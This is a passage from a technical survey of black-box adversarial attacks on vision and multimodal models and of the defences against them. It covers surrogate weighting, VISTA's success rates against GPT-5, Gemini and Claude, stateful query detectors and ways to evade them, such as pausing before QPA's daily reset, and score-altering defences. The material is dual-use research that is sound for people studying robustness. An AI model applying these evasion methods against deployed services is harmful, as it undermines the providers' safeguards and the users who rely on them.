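$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{\theta}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)+\tau\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

BMAT optimizes the perturbation to fool the surrogate while updating the surrogate's parameters to resist the perturbation and keep the clean image correctly classified. This is adversarial training, run for about ten steps, after which BMAT restores the original parameters. The hybrid batch attack may also have hardened its surrogates, but unintentionally.

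The outer problem chooses the perturbation $\delta_0$ from which the inner one starts:

$$\max_{\|\delta_0\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_P(x+\delta^*(\delta_0)),y\big).$$

Here $\delta^*(\delta_0)$ is the perturbation after the inner steps, and $f_P$ is a *pseudo-surrogate*, which is an Inception-V3 network in the main experiments. The attacker has access to the pseudo-surrogate's input gradient, but not the target's, and can therefore tune all the pixel values of $\delta_0$ at once.

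The published derivation treats $\delta^*$ as an optimum of the inner problem. But at a true local optimum, a small change in the starting point would not change the result, so the outer gradient would be zero. The method depends on stopping the inner loop early, so the derivation justifies it only loosely.

An ablation with segmentation models on Cityscapes adds the two parts to a momentum attack one at a time. The table shows the remaining overlap in per cent, where a lower value again means a stronger attack. The CNN columns are averages over seven convolutional targets, and the transformer columns are averages over two transformer targets.

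| Attack | DeepLabV3 surrogate, CNN targets | DeepLabV3 surrogate, transformer targets | FCN surrogate, CNN targets | FCN surrogate, transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 5.2 | 38.2 | 4.2 | 33.3 |
| + learned start | 2.2 | 37.1 | 2.9 | 33.6 |
| + surrogate adaptation | 2.7 | 35.6 | 3.3 | 32.5 |

Most of the attack's success on convolutional targets came from the learned start. Adapting the surrogate then weakened the attack slightly on all of them but strengthened it on both transformers. The pseudo-surrogate for these runs was a convolutional network, which may be why the learned start helped so little on transformers.

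Results with different pseudo-surrogates support this. With DeepLabV3 as the surrogate, using the transformer Segformer in the outer problem left the transformer target Setr with 41.9% overlap, compared with about 45.4% for either of two convolutional pseudo-surrogates. The better of those two produced stronger attacks than Segformer on most of the convolutional targets. The outer objective steers the attack towards the pseudo-surrogate's model family. An attacker without the target's answers has to guess which family to use, but a few queries could identify the right one.

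The second model isn't essential. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues replaced Inception-V3 with randomly varied versions of the surrogate, a ResNet-50. The success rate averaged over ten targets still rose from 13.4% for PGD to 18.9%, although a single target, MobileNet, accounts for nearly half of that gain. Extra computation doesn't explain BMAT's advantage. When each attack was allowed 40 gradient computations, BMAT averaged 15.0% and PGD averaged 8.0%, which was no better than PGD's result with ten.

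### Weights from a multimodal model's answers

VISTA does use the target's answers, and it comes with the closest thing to a placebo test. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) applies it to the same kind of target as IAU-FOA. Before crafting a perturbation, the attacker covers parts of the image with grey patches and records how the target multimodal model's description changes. The results form a map $H$ of the regions the description depends on. The attacker then optimises the perturbation on eight surrogate encoders, without querying the target again to test candidates.

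The map affects the surrogate weights through

$$w_i=\exp\Big(-\frac{|p_i-p_0|}{\sigma}\Big)\,\big(1+\max(0,\mathrm{corr}(A_i,H))\big).$$

These encoders process an image in square patches, $p_i$ pixels wide, and $A_i$ shows which patches encoder $i$ attends to most. The second factor favours encoders that attend to the regions the answers picked out. The first factor doesn't depend on the answers and favours encoders whose patches are close in size to the grey ones, with $p_0=32$ and $\sigma=12.8$. It is 1 for an encoder with 32-pixel patches and about 0.24 for one with 14-pixel patches, so the encoder with 32-pixel patches starts with about four times the weight. The answers can at most double a weight at this stage. A further adjustment for each family of encoders could raise the combined effect to a factor of 3.2 if agreement with the map were perfect.

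The map also decides where in the image the perturbation may be strongest, so its effect on the attack is wider than its effect on the weights. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested each version on 100 image pairs per target, with these success rates in per cent:

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from the target, 121 queries | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| Map from the target, 61 queries | 90 | 79 | 59 |
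| Map from Qwen3-VL, no target queries | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| No map | 91 | 83 | 19 |
| Map from the target, no surrogate weighting | 84 | 71 | 56 |

Qwen3-VL is an open model that the attacker can run locally, and its map is also built from 121 answers. Using the target's own answers instead gained four to six successes per hundred attacks, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three targets. Pooled across targets, the attack succeeded 252 times in 300 with the target's answers and 238 times with Qwen3-VL's, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors if the attacks are treated as independent. With 61 answers from the target, the attack did worse than with 121 from Qwen3-VL. The success rate on Claude ranged from 53% to 68% depending on how the map combined its four measures of response, a far larger effect than that of changing the source of the answers.

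On Claude Sonnet 4.6, results rose from 19% without a map to 64% or 70% with one. This is good evidence that some model's answers can help, but weak evidence that they need to come from the target.

Surrogate weighting matters, since removing it (last row) lowered the score by 13 or 14 points on every target. But this ablation removes the patch-size factor along with the agreement factor. On GPT-5 and Gemini, removing the map lowered the score much less than removing the weights did. If the attack without a map kept the patch-size factor, as the formula suggests, most of the benefit of weighting on those two targets came from that factor, which doesn't depend on the target's answers. A run that kept the patch-size factor and set the correlation to zero, with the map still guiding the perturbation, would show what the answers contribute through the weights.

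### Mixing perturbations instead of models

Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, also search over a small set of weights, but the weights belong to three finished perturbations and not to surrogate models. One perturbation changes many pixels a little, another changes only a few, and the third warps the image slightly. Language models choose the settings for each. With $\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3$ for the three, the attacker forms $\delta(w)=\sum_m w_m\delta_m$ and looks for the weights that maximise

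$$S(w)=\lambda\,p_T(w)+(1-\lambda)\,\bar p_S(w)-\mu\max\big(0,\;\tau-\mathrm{SSIM}(w)\big).$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability that the target gives to the class the attacker wants, and $\bar p_S$ is the average of that probability over two surrogates. SSIM measures how similar the altered image looks to the original, with 1 for identical images, and the last term penalises mixes whose SSIM falls below a threshold $\tau$. The attacker searches by randomised hill climbing, trying a random change to the weights and keeping it if the score rises. This needs no gradient, and because the three weights sum to one, the search covers only two numbers.

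The test used 710 computer-generated images and classifiers that separate real images from fake ones. The surrogates were a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and the target was a vision transformer. ARMOR fooled the target on 39.6% of images, compared with 19.6% for the next best attack, a version of PGD. Averaging the three perturbations with equal weights fooled it on 1.0%.

In that last comparison, the equal mix also barely altered the image, which weakens the evidence for adaptive weights. Its average SSIM was 0.96, against 0.70 for the full attack. Distortion isn't the whole explanation, because the PGD attack distorted images more (0.56) and succeeded half as often. But the full attack raises its perturbation limit when the target's confidence stops improving, so the target's answers may have helped by allowing larger changes as well as by improving the mix.

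Lee and colleagues report no run with $\lambda$ set to zero, which would drop the target from the score and keep everything else. In another ablation, they removed the language model's initial analysis of the image, and success fell to 0.6%. If that version still optimized against the target's output, as the algorithm implies, then feedback on the mix achieved almost nothing by itself. It is also unclear whether the target supplied feedback in the main test, because they describe it as a blind model the attacker cannot access, yet include its probability in the score and in the algorithm's inputs.

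### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares weights set with and without the target's answers under equal conditions. The closest is Cai and colleagues' test on object detectors, where balancing the weights without queries and searching for weights with queries helped by similar amounts, and combining the two worked best. The target's answers seem to add something that balancing doesn't, but the search also had more attempts.

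Results from different papers can't be reliably compared, even when their settings look similar. VISTA and IAU-FOA used the same perturbation budget, the same number of steps and images from the same two collections. When success requires a similarity rating of at least 0.5, VISTA with the target's answers succeeded on 31% of pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and IAU-FOA without any answers succeeded on 74%. This gap doesn't show that answers are worthless, because FOA-Attack, the earlier version of IAU-FOA, also scored very differently on that model in the two studies. It scored 20% in the VISTA experiments, where a rating of 0.3 was enough, and 47% in the IAU-FOA experiments under the stricter rule. The choice of surrogates and images evidently affects the results more than the methods the two papers tested.

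A fair experiment would fix the surrogates, the images, the budget, the number of optimisation steps and the number of candidates sent to the target. It would vary only the weights, which could be equal, random, computed from the surrogates' scores, or fitted to the target's answers. Every version would keep the candidate that did best on the target, so that extra attempts helped them all equally. A fifth version would run the same fitting procedure on answers from a different model, as VISTA does for its map. This would preserve the size and timing of the weight changes but break their link to the target. To detect a rise from 80% to 85% reliably, each version would need about 900 images, or fewer if the analysis paired results on the same image. VISTA's comparison used 100 images per target.

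## Robust targets and defended services

Nearly all the targets discussed so far were ordinary classifiers that returned their unaltered output for every query. A company can also train its model to resist attack, watch for suspicious queries or change what the model returns. These measures affect different parts of an adaptive attack, and few of the studies behind them tested surrogate-based attacks.

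### BASES against adversarially trained models

*RobustBlack*, first posted in December 2024, ran BASES and a dozen other black-box attacks against adversarially trained ImageNet models. The attacks were untargeted, covered 5,000 images and could change each pixel value by up to four levels. Using ten ordinary surrogates with different architectures, BASES fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.08% of images and an adversarially trained one on 2.83%.

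In a second experiment, BASES used two robust surrogates, a WideResNet-101-2 and a Swin-B transformer, apparently in place of the ten ordinary ones. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those of AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks with full access to the target) and a momentum-based transfer attack that used only the robust WideResNet-101-2 as its surrogate and made no queries.

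| Target | AutoAttack | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates | Momentum attack, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | – | 81.08 | 17.94 | 15.96 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 50.53 | 2.36 | 11.95 | 12.44 |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 25.95 | 1.16 | 12.02 | 9.67 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L, combined | 25.48 | 4.77 | 11.77 | 7.59 |
| Swin-L, robust | 25.98 | 1.26 | 12.55 | 8.94 |

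Robust surrogates raised BASES's success rate on Swin-L, the strongest defence in the ranking the study used, from 1.26% to 12.55%. This is almost half the 25.98% that AutoAttack achieved with full access to the model. BASES reached a similar share of AutoAttack's success rate on ConvNeXt-L and the combined model, but less than a quarter of it on the robust ResNet-18.

The choice of surrogates probably explains this difference. The Swin-B surrogate came from the same research group as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L and had the same kind of training. The combined model also builds on that group's work. The robust ResNet-18 target came from another group and had simpler training. On that target, the momentum attack did slightly better than BASES despite using one surrogate and no feedback. An attacker without a surrogate from the target's defence family should therefore expect less than the headline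 figure.

Robust surrogates made BASES much less effective against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same trade-off that robust local ensembles had shown on CIFAR-10. Among the robust targets, the combined model, which mixes a robust network with an ordinary one, was the most vulnerable to BASES with ordinary surrogates, even though it resisted AutoAttack as well as any other. A target's resistance to white-box attacks evidently doesn't fully determine how well it resists attacks that use a particular set of surrogates.

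The gradients fit this pattern. *RobustBlack* compares the cosine similarity between models' gradients and shows that a robust target's gradients align more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the models differ greatly in architecture and size.

### Reweighting and retraining without a similar surrogate

If every surrogate's gradient is nearly orthogonal to the target's, no choice of weights can help much. Suppose ten ordinary surrogates have orthogonal gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of 0.01 to the target's. Equal weights give a combined cosine of 0.03, which is the highest any weights can achieve.

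Once a robust surrogate with a cosine of 0.20 is added, equal weights give 0.09, while the best weights give 0.20. But BASES changes the weights only slightly. With ten surrogates, each weight starts at 0.1, and the settings in *RobustBlack* change it in steps of 0.005 over 20 rounds, by about 10% in total. Here, raising the robust surrogate's weight by 10% and lowering all the others by 10% would raise the cosine only from 0.09 to 0.10. Real robust models also tend to have smaller gradients, which further reduces their influence on the sum.

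More queries or PGD steps didn't make up for unsuitable surrogates. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, doubling the number of queries raised BASES's success from 13.76% to 14.05% on the robust ResNet-50 and from 4.79% to 4.99% on Swin-L. With a budget of four levels, quadrupling the PGD steps per image left success on the robust ResNet-50 unchanged at 2.56%. Doubling the queries helped TREMBA more, raising its success on the robust ResNet-50 from 32.67% to 37.79% at 16 levels. TREMBA searches a generator's input space, so it isn't limited to weighted sums of surrogate gradients.

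It would make more sense to use the target's first answers to choose between a robust and an ordinary ensemble. The ordinary ensemble fools the ordinary ResNet-50 on about four images in five but the robust models on fewer than one in 20, so a handful of images would usually be enough to tell which kind of target it is. *RobustBlack* recommends choosing surrogates according to the target's apparent robustness but doesn't test a procedure for doing so.

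Retraining a robust surrogate can remove its robustness. The transfer attack LGV trains its surrogate for several more passes at a high learning rate and saves copies along the way. When it started from the robust WideResNet-101-2, all ten saved copies had a robust accuracy of 0%. Another attack, GHOST, perturbs the network without retraining it, and its ten copies had an average robust accuracy of 51.54%. GHOST fooled Swin-L on 8.16% of images, while LGV fooled it on 1.57%.

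Fine-tuning on a target's outputs is usually gentler than this, and outputs for inputs near a robust target's decision boundary might even help preserve the surrogate's robustness. But none of the retraining attacks in this report includes a check that the surrogate is still robust after an update.

### Detecting related queries

*Stateful detection* leaves the model unchanged. The service stores a compact fingerprint of each query and looks for later queries that resemble it, because most query attacks send many slightly different versions of one image. It can then reject suspicious queries or block the account.

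Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, look for patterns across a whole series of queries. Their detector, QPA, works as follows:

1. It computes a set of hash values for each new image. The similarity between two images is the share of hash values they have in common.
2. It links the new image to the most similar earlier one, provided the similarity exceeds a threshold set on ordinary images.
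3. It adds up the similarities within each group of linked images and uses a statistical test to pick out groups with unusually high totals.
4. A small neural network examines the shape of each such group with more than 15 images, because attacks tend to produce a branching structure that ordinary queries don't.

Li and colleagues tested QPA on four image datasets, with attack queries making up 1% of the traffic. On average, it caught 96% of attack queries and wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary ones. They also tested an adaptive attack that learns from the detector's rejections. The attack succeeded 4.08% of the time against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, two older detectors that compare queries in pairs.

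*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a test of the target's scores. Once the detector has found at least 15 similar images, it tests whether their successive scores are correlated. During an attack, confidence in the original class drifts as each query builds on earlier ones. Harmless images can also look alike, as frames from a security camera do, but the target's confidence in them has no particular trend.

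Across five attacks, the detector caught every attack query on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, to within rounding. Its false-positive rate averaged 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The meaning of the 6% is unclear because Lee and colleagues define the rate in two ways, first as the share of ordinary queries that the detector flags and then as the share of flagged queries that are ordinary. A 6% rate would be a serious problem for a busy service under the first definition but could be quite acceptable under the second.

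Later tests were less favourable to stateful detection. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues re-examined QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet, three detectors previously reported to strongly resist the earlier adaptive attack. Li and colleagues had tested QPA mostly with Euclidean budgets. In Ali and colleagues' tests of QPA, Square Attack succeeded on only 1% of images under a Euclidean budget, but on 32.5% under a maximum-norm budget of about 13 levels, even though QPA flagged 98.1% of the queries in the maximum-norm test. Most of the surrogate attacks in earlier sections use the maximum norm.

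Ali and colleagues also designed an attack to make its queries look less alike. With repeated attempts, it succeeded on 54.5% of images against QPA and 39% against AdvQDet at that budget. At a budget of about 23 levels, its success rate against AdvQDet rose to 75.5%, but randomly cropping and resizing each incoming image reduced this to 49%. Detection therefore seems more useful combined with another defence than alone.

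### Attacks that finish within a few queries

None of these three studies tested an attack that uses a surrogate. Li and colleagues used NES, the Square Attack and four hard-label attacks. Without a defence, these needed on average between 167 and about 50,000 queries per success. Lee and colleagues used SimBA, the Square Attack and three hard-label attacks, and added the first 50 queries from each attack to the test traffic. Ali and colleagues used versions of the Square Attack, and they note that nobody has systematically tested stateful detectors against transfer attacks.

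This is a large gap, because BASES needed only about three or fewer queries per image on ordinary ImageNet models. Both newer detectors wait for about 15 similar images before they decide, so an attack that short would normally finish first. Li and colleagues saw this problem in their own results, where their adaptive version of the Square Attack still succeeded on 20% of CIFAR-10 images. They attribute this to images on which the attack could succeed within ten queries.

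The older detectors react sooner. All the figures in this table come from Li and colleagues. The last column covers ordinary face videos, in which successive frames look alike.

| Detector | Average queries before first detection | Ordinary queries flagged (%) | Video frames flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 5.1 | 0.77 | 31.68 |
| PIHA | 5.0 | 0.17 | 23.66 |
| QPA | 20.2 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

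None of the three detectors both reacts within a few queries and seldom flags similar but innocent images, so a service has to choose between the two. AdvQDet has the same problem. It reportedly detects attacks after three queries, but Ali and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of images of 80 km/h speed-limit signs at one of its two threshold settings and 72.63% at the stricter one.

Even an instant detector can't recognise an attack from its first query. In the tests on AdvQDet, the standard Square Attack succeeded on 4.5% of images, always on the first query. BASES's first query also succeeded on more than half of the images in its main experiment. A fast detector could block the later queries that adjust the weights, but not the static part of the attack.

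Robust training and detection might work better together than these separate results suggest. BASES uses few queries only when it succeeds early. Against a robust target, it fails on most images and uses up its query budget, which leaves more queries for a detector to analyze. None of these studies tested the two defenses together.

Spreading queries over many images raises a similar problem. QueryNet attacks thousands of images in parallel and often needs only a few queries for each, so many of its groups of queries would be too small for QPA to examine. When Li and colleagues tested QPA on simultaneous attacks against different images, it found 94% of the attack queries. But they mixed only four attacks at a time and used the first 200 queries from each, so every image still produced a long series.

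The estimate of how long an evasive attack would take also assumes that the attack needs many queries. QPA clears its records every 24 hours, so an attacker could stop just before detection and resume the next day. Li and colleagues divide an average of 6,721 queries per attack by the roughly 20 that QPA allows each day and get 333 days. By the same calculation, a three-query attack would take less than a day.

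Substitute training may be easier to detect because six rounds of Jacobian-based augmentation turn each starting image into 64 related ones, well above the minimum group size. Whether QPA would link them depends on how much each step changes the hash values.

### Defences that alter the scores

A score-based attack usually keeps a change to the input if the target's loss falls. A service can exploit this by returning altered scores that leave the top class unchanged. Chen and colleagues introduced such a defence, AAA, in their 2022 paper *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*. AAA alters the scores so that an attack that lowers the loss computed from them often moves in the wrong direction. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet with a perturbation budget of eight pixel levels, accuracy under 2,500 queries of the Square Attack was 80.59% with AAA and 67.44% with adversarial training, the best earlier defence.

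Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found that attacks adapted to AAA could recover much of the lost ground, and proposed a less predictable alteration. Let $m$ be the true margin, meaning the value of the untargeted margin loss before the defence alters it. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$. If $b$ is the bottom of the interval that contains $m$, the service reports

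$$b+h\tau+(1-h)(m-b)\quad\text{or}\quad b+h\tau-h(m-b).$$

The first expression rises with the true margin, and the second falls. Each interval consists of narrow strips that alternate between the two, so the attacker can't tell which applies.

Fu and colleagues used $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$. With their choice of strips, an image with a true margin of 4.0 appears to have a margin of 0.60. Starting from that image, the attacker rejects a better one with a true margin of 3.5, because it appears as 0.75, and accepts a worse one with a true margin of 4.5, because it appears as 0.45.

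The tests of the defence used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with up to 2,500 queries and a perturbation budget of about 13 levels. The only attacks were the Square Attack and three variants adapted to defences that alter scores. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 in per cent.

| Defence | No attack | Standard Square Attack | Worst of the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
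| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random noise added to the input | 95.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| AAA, original version | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 |
| AAA, revised version | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100 | 72.3 | 60.9 |

Dashed Line Defense also had the best worst-case accuracy on the other two models. But the attack variant that lowered its accuracy to 60.9% is weak, since it left even the undefended model with 58.1%. A better search that tolerates misleading scores could lower the defended model's accuracy further, so 60.9% is not a guaranteed minimum.

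Ordinary users still get the right label, but the confidence score is less reliable. If only two classes matter, a true margin of 4.0 means about 98% confidence, while the reported margin of 0.60 means about 65%. That may be harmless in a photo-tagging service, but it would matter to someone who uses the score to decide which cases need a human check.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026) describes a defence that chooses output probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would estimate from them points away from the true one. The defence needs no retraining, and the paper reports much lower attack success with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

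The effect on an adaptive surrogate would depend on how the attack uses the scores. LeBA learns from small differences between two answers, which Dashed Line Defense often reverses. But the two expressions above have slopes of 0.7 and −0.3, so their average slope is still slightly positive. A surrogate trained on many answers might average out some of the deception, whereas a search that compares two answers at a time can't. Fu and colleagues' experiments don't cover this case.

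BASES would be a particularly informative attack to test against altered scores. Its first image doesn't depend on the scores, but altering them would make its later choices between two weightings unreliable. If it still succeeded almost as often, that would be good evidence that its success comes from the surrogates and repeated attempts rather than from finding better weights.

### Returning labels without scores

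A service can also return only the top class. This removes the information that most of the attacks in this report use to update their surrogates, weights or coefficients, but it doesn't prevent transfer attacks or attacks designed to use only labels.

| Attack | With labels only |
|---|---|
| Substitute training | Works as published |
| Hybrid batch attack | Can still retrain its surrogates, but needs a different query attack |
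| LeBA, QueryNet | Lose both their training data and their test of progress |
| MCG | Keeps its pretrained generator, but loses the scores used for tuning |
| Simulator Attack, P-RGF, P-BO | Stop working in their published form |
| BASES | Sends a fixed series of images prepared on a surrogate |
| Prior-OPT, Contract And Conquer | Work as published |

For BASES, withholding scores prevents the weight search on the target without necessarily preventing the attack.

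Attacks that use only labels also continue to improve. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports higher success than earlier hard-label attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. A randomised version of the attack evaded Blacklight, which detected nearly every run of the competing attacks.

Withholding scores makes detection easier in one respect, because hard-label attacks can need tens of thousands of similar queries, as Lee and colleagues point out, and these give a detector much more evidence. The service can still compute the scores privately and apply Lee and colleagues' test for drifting confidence. Some services can't withhold scores because their customers need them, and altered scores are intended for those services.

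## What updating a surrogate costs in queries

An attacker can update a surrogate with *dedicated queries*, which serve only to fit or update it, or with *by-product* answers, which the attack on an image produces anyway. By-product answers require no extra queries, but updating on them can make a surrogate worse, as in the hybrid batch attack on CIFAR-10. The number of queries per image also depends on whether an update made on one image still helps on the next.

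| Attack | What the attacker updates | What the target must return | Queries used for updating | Does it help on the next image? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute training | Surrogate's parameters | Top class | Dedicated, 6,400 for six rounds from 100 images | Yes | Full retraining every round |
| Hybrid batch attack | Local models' parameters | Scores for the query attack, labels for retraining | By-product | Yes on MNIST, harmful on ordinary CIFAR-10 targets | Retraining every 50 or 100 images |
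| LeBA | Surrogate's parameters | Scores | By-product | Yes | A gradient of a gradient for every 24 query pairs |
| QueryNet | Parameters and architecture of three surrogates | Scores | By-product, plus one query per clean image | Yes, across the whole pool | 4 to 7 GPU-hours for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images |
| MCG | Surrogate's last layers, then the generator | Scores | By-product, plus one query per clean image | Yes, through stored answers | Pretraining, then tuning for each image |
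| Simulator Attack | Simulator's parameters | Scores | By-product | Pretraining does; tuning uses only the ten latest pairs | Over 72 GPU-hours of pretraining |
| BASES | Ensemble weights | Scores | By-product, since every test image is also an attempt | No | 18 seconds per query with 20 surrogates |
| P-RGF | One coefficient | Scores | Dedicated, a few per step | No | One surrogate gradient per step |
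| P-BO | One coefficient and a correction to the surrogate's loss | Scores | By-product | No | A statistical model and a PGD run per query |
| Prior-OPT | Weights on surrogate gradients | Top class | Dedicated binary searches | No | One gradient per surrogate and step |
| Contract And Conquer | Surrogate's parameters | Top class or scores | Dedicated starting set, then by-product | The starting set does, the local fit doesn't | Repeated retraining for each image |

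Query counts are hard to compare between attacks that need different outputs from the target. *SoK*, a 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues, notes that with 10,000 queries the best hard-label attack succeeds on about 20% of targeted attempts, while score-based attacks succeed on nearly all.

BASES resets every weight to $1/N$ at the start of each image, so it gains nothing from earlier images. An attacker could instead start with the weights that worked before, without using extra queries. This would also let the weights move further, because updates would accumulate across images. A hundred images with two updates each would provide 200 updates, or ten for each of 20 weights. At the published step size, that is enough to double a weight or reduce it to zero, if we ignore the rescaling. The published algorithm doesn't do this, so whether the best weights are similar from one image to the next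 remains untested.

### When dedicated queries pay off

If an attacker spends $Q$ dedicated queries on a surrogate, and the better surrogate then saves an average of $s$ queries per image, the spending pays off after

$$n=\frac{Q}{s}$$

images. LeBA provides usable values of $s$, because Yang and colleagues froze its trained surrogate and tested it on 1,000 new images. On Inception-V3 it saved 31.7 queries per image. If that training had taken 5,000 dedicated queries, the attacker would have recovered them after 158 images. The 5,000 is hypothetical, since LeBA trains on by-product answers and has no such cost to recover.

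The table applies the same hypothetical cost to all five targets. In the last two columns, each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries.

| Target | Saved per image, successes only | Images to break even | Saved per image, failures included | Images to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 31.7 | 158 | 41.5 | 121 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.2 | 379 | 13.2 | 379 |
| VGG-16 | 2.4 | 2,084 | 2.4 | 2,084 |
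| Inception-V4 | 29.2 | 172 | 38.7 | 130 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 35.0 | 143 | 34.2 | 147 |

The break-even estimate is very unreliable when the saving per image is small. On VGG-16, the attacker would break even after 1,137 images if the true saving were 4.4 queries per image, but only after 12,500 images if it were 0.4.

Some dedicated queries recur with every image and must be subtracted from the saving. With $c$ such queries per image, the formula becomes $n=Q/(s-c)$, and the attacker never breaks even if $c\ge s$. QueryNet sends each clean image to the target once. That query mattered little on one CIFAR-10 model, where QueryNet saved 37 queries per image. But on the commercial MNIST classifier under the maximum norm, it saved only 1.0 query per image over the Square Attack, and that saving disappears if the published averages leave out the clean-image query, as they seem to.

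For substitute training, the formula's fixed term can come from a run that used 6,400 queries and produced a surrogate whose examples fooled the target 78.7% of the time. Suppose the alternative is the Square Attack, which averaged 50.2 queries per success on an MNIST model at the same perturbation budget. An attacker who sends one transferred image first, and runs the Square Attack only if it fails, would use about 38 fewer queries per image and break even after roughly 170 images. But the Square Attack failed on about 5% of images. If each of those failures counts as 10,000 queries, the break-even point drops to about 15 images. Both break-even figures are rough, because the two experiments used different targets and an image that resists one attack may well resist the other.

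Methods that try to copy the whole target model can require far more queries. *SoK* gives the example of DisGUIDE, a model-stealing attack that uses at least four million queries on CIFAR-10 models. Suya and colleagues note that the attacker has to do this only once. But even if the stolen copy reduced the Square Attack's 53 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet to one, it would save as many queries as the theft used only after about 77,000 images. That is more than the 60,000 images in the entire dataset.

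### When a surrogate goes out of date

The break-even formula assumes that the saving lasts, but it may shrink if the attacker moves on to new kinds of image. LeBA's second batch doesn't test this because both batches came from ImageNet. MCG's query savings fell from about 80% to between 38 and 57% when the surrogate and generator were trained on a dataset with different classes, which suggests that the loss can be large. That experiment changed the surrogate's training data as well as the images, so it gives only a rough idea of how much of the saving a tuned surrogate would lose.

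The provider can also replace the target model. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng and colleagues measured transfer between 12 ImageNet models from four families, such as three sizes of ResNet, and found substantial transfer within every family. They also compared three ordinary models with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures and found very little transfer between the two groups in general. With one transfer attack, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, not the ordinary ResNet-50. A surrogate would therefore probably work better after an upgrade to a larger version of the same network than after a switch to an adversarially trained version. A surrogate tuned closely to one model may be more sensitive to such changes than these pretrained models.

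None of the experiments behind the table above tests whether updating can keep up with a target that changes partway through. *SoK* leaves dynamically changing targets out of its taxonomy. Cai and colleagues cite a 2019 research agenda by Ian Goodfellow that proposes dynamic models as a defence, but they don't test BASES against one.

The formula still gives a minimum lifetime for the target model. If the provider changes the model before the attacker has reached $n$ images, the dedicated queries will outnumber the queries they save. By-product training has no such threshold, and LeBA seems to learn quickly enough to benefit within a single batch. On its first 1,000 images against Inception-V3, it saved 80% as many queries while still learning as the finished surrogate did on the same images. If it relearned equally fast after every change, a new model every 1,000 images would reduce its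 benefit by only about a fifth. But it might relearn more slowly from a surrogate fitted to the old target, which is a reason to keep a copy of the original surrogate.

A large change in the target should be easy to notice. BASES's first image fooled VGG-19 in 54% of cases. If attempts on different images were independent and the target had not changed, ten consecutive failures would have a probability of less than one in 2,000. Zheng and colleagues suggest a finer measure, *adversarial divergence*, which compares the distributions of perturbations that fool two models. Across their 12 models, pairs with lower divergence had higher transfer rates. They propose measuring it against a target that accepts queries and using it to guide fine-tuning, but estimating the target's distribution would require more queries.

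### Failed attacks and query limits

Averaging queries over only the successful attacks can make a method that often fails look efficient. Yang and colleagues attacked an Inception-V3 protected by a denoiser, a network that tries to remove perturbations before classification. Bandits averaged 760 queries per successful attack and SimBA averaged 972, but Bandits succeeded on only 20.3% of images, compared with 98.0% for SimBA.

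With a success rate $p$, an average of $a$ queries per successful attack and a limit of $C$ queries, the average over all images is

$$pa+(1-p)C.$$

This gives 8,124 queries per image for Bandits and 1,152 for SimBA. Dividing by the success rate gives about 40,000 queries per successful attack for Bandits and about 1,200 for SimBA.

*BlackboxBench* averages query counts over successful attacks only and reports the success rate separately. In one analysis, Zheng and colleagues divide the average query count by the success rate to measure how hard a model is to attack. For the example above, this would give about 3,700 for Bandits and 990 for SimBA. This ranks the two attacks correctly, but the ratio counts a failed attack as if it used no more queries than a successful one, when it used every query allowed.

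Whether failures are counted also affects conclusions about learning. With failures excluded, LeBA's frozen surrogate seems better on the first batch of images against Inception-V4 than the version that was still learning, using 322 queries rather than 347. With failures included, it is slightly worse, at 477 queries to 473.

Different query limits also distort the averages. Suppose an attack fools 90 images with ten queries each and ten more with 5,000 each. Raising the limit from 500 queries to 10,000 would raise its success rate from 90% to 100% and its average from ten queries per success to 509. *BlackboxBench* allows 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks but 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would otherwise fail on every image.

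Cai and colleagues allowed their own attack, BASES, 50 queries and its competitors 500, although the earlier papers on TREMBA and GFCS had used limits of 10,000 and 50,000. The lower limits suit an attacker with restricted access. On VGG-19, TREMBA averaged 92 queries with 89.2% success, and BASES averaged 3.0 with 95.9%, a query ratio of about 31. If these averages cover only successes and each failure counts as 500 queries for both attacks, the averages become 136 and 23, a ratio of about six. If each BASES failure instead counts as the 50 queries it used, the ratio is about 28. Counting 500 queries per failure makes sense for an attacker who needs every image and would have to continue with another method.

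### Unequal surrogates and shared training data

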